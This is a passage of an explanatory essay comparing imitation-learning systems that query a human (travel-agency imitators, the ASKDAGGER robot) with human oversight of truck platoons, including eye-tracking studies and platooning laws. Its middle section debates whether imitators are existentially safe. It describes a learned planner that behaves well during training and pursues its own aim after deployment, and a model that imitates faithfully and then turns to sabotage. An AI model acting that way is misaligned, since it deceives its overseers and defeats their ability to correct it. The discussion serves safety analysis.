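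This program has a much clearer measure of success than Cohen and colleagues' imitator, namely the reward it loses, but it requires stricter assumptions. Its mentor must respond to a given situation in the same way every time, whereas Cohen and colleagues' demonstrator can act partly at random and respond to everything that has happened so far. Both approaches need the demonstrator's real policy to belong to a known set.

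The program must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. A truck whose sensors cannot distinguish ice from a wet road would apply the mentor's answer about one to the other.

### A robot that checks its plans with a teacher

Engineers who need a working robot set a threshold for uncertainty and measure how many failures it misses. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a version of DAgger for robots that pick things up and put them down. The robot plans which bolt to pick up, for example, and which hole to put it in, then calculates how uncertain it is. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the robot shows the plan to a human teacher, who approves or corrects it.

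The teacher can also use a wrong plan as an example by pairing it with a command it would correctly carry out. If the robot is told to fetch the red bolt but plans to fetch the yellow one, the teacher can save that plan as the right response to "fetch the yellow bolt."

The threshold adjusts itself to meet a target that the user sets. In the robot tests, the target was that the robot should ask about 90% of the plans that would have failed. It also asked about 20% of all plans at random, however certain it was. These random queries matter because a robot that asks only when it is uncertain would never learn of its confident mistakes. To meet the target, the threshold itself has to catch 87.5% of the failures, and the random queries catch a fifth of the rest:

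0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9

The researchers trained ten simulated robots on each of four tasks, with 300 demonstrations per robot. The share of failures that led to a query stayed close to the target on all four tasks, and also in a test with a real robot arm that learned to put bolts of four colours into seven holes in a model engine. In simulation, the robots did at least as well as those trained with two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and the teacher had to demonstrate the right action much less often.

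These settings imply a fairly high rate of queries. If 30 of a robot's 100 plans would fail, it asks about 27 of them and carries out the other three without asking. It also asks about at least a fifth of the 70 good plans, so it makes at least 41 queries. Once only five plans in 100 would fail, the robot carries out a failing plan without asking about once in 200 plans, but it still makes at least about 24 queries per 100 plans. The imitator in the travel agency asked about only 4% of its recommendations, but it had a list that was certain to contain the right model.

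Missing one failure in ten is acceptable when the result is a misplaced bolt. A truck would need a far higher target for catching failures, and its engineers would then have few failures from which to set the threshold. The threshold also relies on recent experience, so it may be wrong just after conditions change. The robot has to wait for the teacher to look at its plan, so Luijkx and colleagues recommend the method for choosing between actions such as grasping and inserting, not for fast control.

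### Are imitators safe in principle?

All these methods try to make a machine act as its demonstrator would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program far more capable than today's, if trained only to imitate people, would very probably not cause human extinction.

They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then let humanity die out. A program that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person, and better training makes imitation more accurate. They conclude that anyone who thinks a program trained to imitate people would be dangerous has to explain why training would fail in this particular way.

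One difficulty is that no person has ever had total control, so an imitator that had it would be far from its examples. In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, one participant worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. This worry applies less to an imitator that would have to gain control itself, since no person has shown it how, than to one that people deliberately put in charge of something important.

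Most of the debate is about whether a program trained to imitate people could end up pursuing goals of its own. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that people plan, so a program that imitates their decisions well should learn to plan too. "Achieve this goal" may be a simpler rule to learn than "achieve this goal the way a person would", and a program that learned the simpler rule might use methods that no person would.

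Cohen and Hutter reply that the program has to fit all its examples. In those examples, people plan with limited effort and never take over the world just to make sure a project succeeds. A program capable of taking over the world should also be able to distinguish that behavior from what people do in the examples.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the more worrying possibility that a trained network might contain a planner with its own aim. The planner could behave well throughout training so that training would not change it, then pursue its aim once the network is in use.

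Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in that paper come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and not from imitation. They also doubt that such a planner would last through training, where it could help only by letting the accurate imitation through. A part of the network that always let it through would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

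They also argue that the planner would have no reason to think about the time after training. Nothing it does during training has a visible effect outside the computation, so it would not learn that its choices could affect the world. This is less convincing for a program that learns from large amounts of text, since the text may explain how companies train and use such programs. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner could know all about computers and still have no model of how its own choices affect them, and that training does not reward it for adding one. Neither paper tests this by experiment, so the disagreement remains over which kind of network would be easier for training to find.

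Taking the lowest estimate gives some protection whoever is right. Suppose one of the imitator's models copies the demonstrator perfectly for 1,000 days and then switches to sabotage. On day 1,001 this model has 90% of the weight, and the true model has 10%. An imitator that averaged its models would commit sabotage with a probability of 90%. For Cohen and colleagues' imitator the probability would be zero, because the true model gives sabotage no chance. It would query the demonstrator instead, and the answer would eliminate the treacherous model. A single neural network has no other model to check it against, which is a good reason to train several and compare them, although they may all share the same fault.

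**Speed and numbers.** Even perfect copies of a safe person may be unsafe if there are enough of them. A person who makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which one in ten million is disastrous, causes a disaster about once in 27 years, but 10,000 perfect copies would cause about one every day. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), imitators that do better than people usually do so by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably, so speed is one of the main reasons to use an imitator as well as a source of risk.

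Cohen and Hutter's argument partly holds despite this objection, because thousands of separate accidents are not a takeover. But it relies on what individual people have done, and no one has worked alongside 10,000 copies of themselves. The theorem about bad events does not help much either, because its limit loosens with the square of the number of steps. An imitator that runs 100 times as fast for the same period has a limit about 10,000 times looser. Clients may also react differently to an instant reply than to one that takes an hour, which would break the condition that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

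**Further training.** A company may want a program that is better than its demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* predicts that imitation will not stay competitive in the long run. The obvious next step is to train the imitator further with rewards.

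Cohen and Hutter accept that this changes the conclusion. They regard advanced reinforcement learners that plan far ahead as a real danger, and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators. Their reassurance therefore applies to a program only as long as its developers leave it as an imitator.

Developers often try to keep the benefits of imitation by penalising the program when it departs from what the imitator would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as programs of this kind, and show that the penalty can fail. An ordinary imitator is never quite sure what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it may give a probability of 1% to something the person would never do. The usual penalty for always choosing that action is the negative logarithm of its probability:

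−ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6

If the action earns more reward than the penalty takes away, the program will take it. The paper proposes replacing the ordinary imitator with the conservative one. If at least one of the kept models ruled the action out, its probability would then be zero and the penalty infinite. Computing this exactly is not feasible at present, so any working version would have to approximate it.

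The idea of assuming the worst came from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an agent that does pursue rewards. The agent judges each plan pessimistically and asks a mentor for help less and less often. It should do at least about as well as its mentor. Its designers think it could do considerably better than some mentors, but they have proved this only for a toy case.

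## How much oversight the human leader provides

Setting an example for a machine is easy to mistake for supervising it. As a demonstrator receives fewer queries, they see less of what the imitator does. The lead driver of a truck platoon has a similar problem from the start of the drive, because the truck that needs watching is behind them.

A leader who sets an example asks the follower only to copy it, so a lead driver who never exceeds 80 km/h never asks the follower to go faster. To supervise the machine, the leader also has to see what it actually does, recognise a fault, and stop the machine before it does harm. In the Norwegian trial, the lead driver slowed down for sharp bends, but the trucks behind sometimes sped up. He then set a better example by taking later bends even more slowly, but this gave him no control over the other trucks.

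### Seeing, recognising and stopping

The operator of a mirroring robot comes closest to supervising it. The operator sees the robot's surroundings through its camera, has nothing else to do, and knows which movement they intended, so a wrong one stands out. If the operator stands still, the robot usually stops within a fraction of a second. This does not help once the robot has begun to fall, so its own controller has to recover its balance.

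When an imitator can ask for help, the demonstrator supervises the cases it asks about very well and the rest not at all. The imitator waits after each query, so the demonstrator can think about the case and prevent a mistake. But the imitator in Cohen and colleagues' simulated travel agency asked about only 4% of its recommendations. A real employee in the demonstrator's position would not see the other 96% unless she went looking for them.

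A lead driver sees a little of what the following truck does, in a mirror or on a display, and may recognise some faults. Whether the driver can stop that truck in time depends on the gap between the trucks and the kind of fault.

### The time a lead driver has

At 80 km/h, the Japanese platoon covers its 9-metre gap in 0.4 seconds, so even a follower with equally good brakes has to start braking within 0.4 seconds of the leader. If it fails to brake by itself, the lead driver has only that long to notice, understand what is wrong and press a button, while also braking for something ahead. A person generally needs a second or more to do this, and in the earlier braking example a one-second delay led to a crash even with equal brakes. The lead driver could ease off the brake to make room, but might then hit whatever they were braking for.

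A safety driver in the follower would have the same 0.4 seconds, so could hardly do better. At such a short gap, the machine itself has to protect against a sudden failure to brake, which is a good reason to duplicate its brakes and computers, as the Japanese engineers did. The typical gap in Alberta was about four seconds, which would give the lead driver more time, but the driver would still have to be looking at the right display when the fault occurred.

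Slow faults are easier to catch. If the follower takes ten seconds or more to drift out of its lane, a lead driver with displays like those in the Japanese cab could notice and end the platoon. A radio link that is getting worse also gives some warning.

### Where lead drivers look

Few researchers have studied lead drivers. Three such studies had only 21 participants in total, and none tested whether a lead driver notices a fault in the truck behind.

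The most informative comes from the German project on the A9 motorway. Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, recorded the eye movements of ten professional drivers. Each drove alone, and in both positions of a two-truck platoon whose follower steered, accelerated and braked itself under its driver's supervision. A display in each cab showed the distance between the trucks and whether they were linked. The researchers analysed five-minute stretches of steady driving, and the first 30 seconds after the trucks began to link or unlink:

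| Driver and situation | Time looking at the road ahead | Time looking at the display |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | About 90% | 6% |
| Leading, steady driving | About 75% | 15% |
| Following, steady driving | About 90% | 5% |
| Leading, while linking or unlinking | About 75% | Over 20% |
| Following, while linking | 70% | 27% |
| Following, while unlinking | 55% | 42% |

The lead driver looked away from the road, although the researchers had expected the driver of the automated truck to do so. Lead drivers checked the display because the second truck was too close for much of it to show in the mirror. One described the feeling that "there is someone else with me that I have to look after".

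Overseeing the follower takes the lead driver's eyes off the road ahead, and the safety argument for following depends on a person watching that road. When the share of time spent looking ahead drops from 90% to 75%, the driver covers 12 more kilometres without looking ahead over an hour at 80 km/h. Castritius and colleagues do not think this necessarily makes the driver less aware of the situation, since the road behind also matters to a lead driver, and car drivers in an earlier simulator study also looked ahead for about 75% of the time. The lead driver also learns little from checking on the follower, because a distance in metres shows whether it is keeping its gap but not whether a car beside it is about to merge.

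Unlinking worried the researchers more. The lead driver had nothing to do at that point, but in the first 20 seconds each driver was looking at their display in about 40% of the recorded cases. If their glances were independent, both would be looking at a screen about 16% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because the same event prompts both of them to look. The study could not measure it because a researcher recorded only one driver per trip.

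Only six drivers had complete data for steady driving. The difference in time spent looking at the road was statistically significant, but the difference in time spent looking at the display was not. Castritius and colleagues suggest that projecting the display onto the windscreen could keep the driver's eyes nearer the road. They also think lead drivers might look at the display less in systems that do not require them to approve each link.

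A better display can also make a driver too comfortable. In *Design of Human–Machine Interface for Truck Platooning Using Driving Simulator*, Sugimachi and Suda (2024) start from the premise that the lead driver of a platoon with driverless followers must keep every truck safe. They had eight men with heavy-vehicle licences lead two simulated driverless trucks, 4 metres apart, past a slow vehicle. Screens replaced the mirrors, and in half the conditions another screen showed the platoon from above, with dangerously close vehicles in red.

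With the view from above, drivers rated safety checks as easier (3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 without it), and their heart rates rose less during the lane change. But they also pulled out with less room, leaving the vehicle behind the platoon an average of 77 metres away after the lane change, compared with 96 metres without the extra view. They may have judged the distance better and so not needed to wait for a larger space. Sugimachi and Suda also suspect that the convenience made them less careful, and some participants warned of the danger of staring at the screen. The experiment tested how well a lead driver can check the surrounding traffic and did not include a malfunctioning follower.

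Leading may also be harder work than driving alone, but the evidence is weak. *A Physiological Evaluation of Driver Workload in the Lead Vehicle* (2025) reports measurements from three drivers on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, with gaps of about 9 metres between vehicles. The drivers' skin was warmer when they led the platoon than when they drove alone, but their heart rhythm and body movement did not differ significantly. The study did not account for the surrounding temperature, which could also have warmed their skin. It also describes the participants as driving the lead truck by hand in one passage and as aboard only as a precaution in another.

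### The person in the following truck

In most trials, the driver in the following truck provided the oversight. This driver can see the road around that truck and can brake or steer. The main doubt is whether someone with so little to do stays alert.

Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017), in *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, tested this in a Swedish simulator with 24 male truck drivers. Each drove for 45 minutes under each of three conditions. In one, the truck had ordinary cruise control set to 82 km/h. In another, partial automation, the truck kept itself 10 metres behind the one ahead while the driver steered. In the third, full automation, the truck also steered itself.

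Partial automation was the most tiring to use. Drivers rated it as more demanding than full automation on both workload questionnaires, significantly so on one. An objective test of how quickly they noticed signals showed no difference. With a trailer filling the view 10 metres ahead, drivers made about eight more steering corrections a minute than with cruise control, and the truck's position in the lane varied more.

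Full automation made drivers sleepier, with ratings averaging 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale than with cruise control. Drivers trusted both kinds of automation less than cruise control, with no clear difference between the two, but believed they were more aware of the situation with automation. Hjälmdahl and colleagues suspect that this belief is wrong, because other studies have found car drivers less prepared for unexpected events when a system drives.

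The experiment did not measure awareness objectively or include any emergencies, so it cannot show how many faults these drivers would have missed. Drivers always had light traffic first and fog last, so it is hard to separate the effects of fog from those of time at the wheel. The trailer blocking their view may also have contributed to their sleepiness.

Castritius and colleagues found no such increase on the real motorway. Drivers in the following truck felt no sleepier than when driving alone, and watched the road just as much. But a researcher sat beside them, the automated driving was frequently interrupted, and each trip lasted only about two hours. One driver said it would "definitely be different" over eight or nine hours. The two studies are compatible if drivers stay alert while the system is new and someone is watching them, but become less alert after months of routine driving.

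The Alberta Motor Transport Association states that the data from the Alberta trial permit no conclusions about how automation or platooning affects drivers. The researchers planned to compare 20 drivers over six months, using questionnaires, eye tracking and brain recordings, but ended up with nine drivers and three weeks. After drivers raised concerns about the system in a pilot study, the project also put a trainer in every cab, which made it almost impossible to study boredom.

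Six drivers who answered the same questionnaire after both legs of a round trip reported more distraction after the return leg. Drivers also tended to find the system less predictable after their last session than after their first, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, it is worrying because a supervisor must know how the system normally behaves to recognise a fault.

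The drivers' complaints suggest why the system was hard to predict. The follower braked harshly when a car cut in close, then sped up again when the car left. The sound that confirmed a command came late, and drivers had to look around the steering wheel to find the button that switched the system on. They were also paid by distance, so a lead driver lost pay when he looked after the follower by holding back to 95 km/h to let it catch up or by waiting while it unloaded.

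### Who answers for an empty truck

The international standard for truck platoons requires a driver in every truck. Japan proposed the standard in 2019, and its economy ministry, METI, announced the publication in *New International Standard Issued for Truck Platooning Systems Proposed by Japan* (2022). The standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2022), covers heavy trucks with automation at SAE Levels 1 and 2, which operates "under the continuous supervision of the drivers". (At Level 1, the system controls either speed or steering, but not both.) It therefore does not cover followers with nobody at the wheel, like those Japan's own project had already run.

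In one type of platoon, the standard lets the leading vehicle or its driver choose the speed and the maximum number of trucks, recommend a minimum gap, and have the final say on who joins. If a control centre is also involved, either it or the leading vehicle can instruct a truck to leave. In another type, all the trucks have equal status and each driver chooses a gap. In both types, each following truck has a driver to supervise it. The lead driver's powers are for organising the platoon and would be of little use if a following truck failed to brake.

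American states disagree about whether the second truck in a platoon needs a driver. Tennessee requires a licensed commercial driver behind the wheel of each commercial vehicle in a platoon, according to PocketLaw's *Operation of a Platoon*. Its law also specifies that the lead vehicle is not towing the others. Japan's "electronic towing," by contrast, treated the followers rather like trailers.

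Pennsylvania also requires a driver in each vehicle, except for one following vehicle with its automated driving system switched on, according to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A*. West Virginia's code allows platoons of up to three vehicles, normally on motorway-type roads. The vehicles behind the leader can run without a driver if their automated driving systems are switched on.

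These exceptions do not make the lead driver the driver of the empty truck. SAE International defines an automated driving system as one that performs the entire driving task, so their wording suggests that the system is driving. A truck that could only repeat its leader's actions would probably not qualify. Permission to run without a driver does not settle who is liable after a crash.

Official checks on these arrangements can also be light. In Pennsylvania, a company files a general plan for its platoons, and the plan counts as approved if the transport department does not respond within 30 days. Tennessee likewise lets a platoon operate if neither of two departments rejects its plan within 30 days. A company could therefore start running platoons before any official has examined how it will supervise them.

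### One driver for two trucks

Platooning with driverless followers is commercially attractive because one driver can move two loads. Boyd, then Peloton's chief executive, said in the webinar reported by FleetOwner that putting a Level 4 truck behind a human-driven one would make drivers "twice as productive". Peloton's product at the time had a driver in each truck, and both had to steer and pay attention throughout. The productivity gain would come from removing the second driver, who watches the road from the following truck.

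Castritius and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much human attention a following truck would lose without its own driver. A driver in the following truck watched the road ahead for about 54 minutes in every hour, while the lead driver looked at the display for about 9. Those 9 minutes would become most of the human attention the second truck received, and the lead driver would spend them looking at a screen that does not show the road ahead of that truck. If there were a third truck, the two followers would have to share them. The 9-minute figure is very uncertain because it varied widely among the six drivers, but even 18 minutes would be far less than the following truck had before.

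The follower would also lose the safety driver, who deals with awkward problems that develop more slowly. A lead driver could perhaps handle some of these by ending the platoon, but a truck with no one in it would still have to go somewhere. A safety driver can take it to the shoulder, put out a warning triangle and check the load.

A company can replace the safety driver with a remote operator. In September 2026, two cabless electric trucks built by the Swedish company Einride began carrying freight between warehouses in Marysville, Ohio. They drive themselves at Level 4 on private land and local public roads, and belong to the same state programme as the I-70 platoon. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports, on the company's word, that a remote operator monitors each truck and can intervene. The article does not state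 how many trucks one operator watches, which strongly affects how much attention each truck gets.

A remote operator who watches a single truck is a better supervisor than a lead driver in most respects, because the operator has no other vehicle to drive and can watch the road around that truck. But if the operator takes a second to react and the link adds half a second, a delay similar to that of truck-to-truck messages over the mobile network in Alberta, a truck at 80 km/h travels 33 metres before it responds. At 30 km/h it travels 12.5 metres. Remote operators are therefore more useful on slow local roads, and for deciding what to do after a truck has stopped, than for preventing a crash at motorway speed.

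Unlike a remote operator, the lead driver provides evidence that a truck has just driven the same road safely. A platoon could have both, with a leader in front and a remote operator watching the driverless trucks. If one operator watched the followers of ten two-truck platoons, 11 people would move 20 loads. That would preserve most of the saving, but the operator could give each truck an average of only six minutes an hour, less than the lead driver's nine. The operator would have to rely on the trucks to signal when they need help, much as a demonstrator relies on an imitator's queries.

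### When an imitator seldom asks

Designers of imitators that ask a human demonstrator for help regard a falling number of queries as success, but fewer queries also mean that the demonstrator sees a smaller share of the decisions. Safety then depends more on proof that the imitator acts as the demonstrator would. The mathematical bounds that Cohen and colleagues proved are much too loose to certify a particular machine.

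Checking a random sample of decisions can partly fill the gap. For example, the sales representative whose imitator answers routine emails alone would have to check about 3,000 random replies, and find nothing wrong, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. At ten checks a day, this would take 300 days. The imitator keeps learning during that time, so the earliest checks become weaker evidence of how it behaves now. Because the checks happen after the replies are sent, they also can't stop a bad reply from losing a client.

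Still, asking a person a few well-chosen questions may work better than having them watch constantly. People who watch a reliable machine for hours may get sleepy, as in the Swedish simulator, while someone who looks at one case in 20 can think it through. Luijkx and colleagues' 2025 robot experiments allow a comparison. When five in 100 of the robot's plans would fail, the teacher sees at least about 24 of the 100, including 90% of the bad ones. If the teacher spots every bad plan they are shown, someone watching all 100 would have to catch more than 90% of the failures to do better. If the teacher misses one in ten of the bad plans they are shown, the person watching all 100 would have to catch more than 81%.

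The researchers compared their robot with other robots that ask for help, not with constant human watching, so this is only indirect evidence that asking is better than constant watching. It does suggest that constant watching must work very well to justify the extra effort. The argument for asking is strongest when the robot also asks about some plans at random, as theirs did.

A query also has to leave the person enough time to answer. When the German platoon unlinked, the system prompted the driver of the second truck to take over, which was in effect a query. Over the next 30 seconds, that driver looked at the display 42% of the time and at the road only 55%. The request drew attention to the screen just when the driver needed to watch the road. An email or a robot arm that has not yet picked up a bolt can wait while someone considers the query carefully, but a truck in traffic needs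 a fallback that works while the driver is still finding out what is wrong.

People who answer only unusual cases may also get worse at the job, since Hjälmdahl and colleagues note that drivers could lose skill in the long run as automation takes over their tasks. The imitator would then be learning from an out-of-practice demonstrator. A company could reduce this risk by giving the demonstrator some ordinary cases, chosen at random, to handle without seeing the imitator's answer. Comparing the two answers would also show how closely the imitator still matches the demonstrator.
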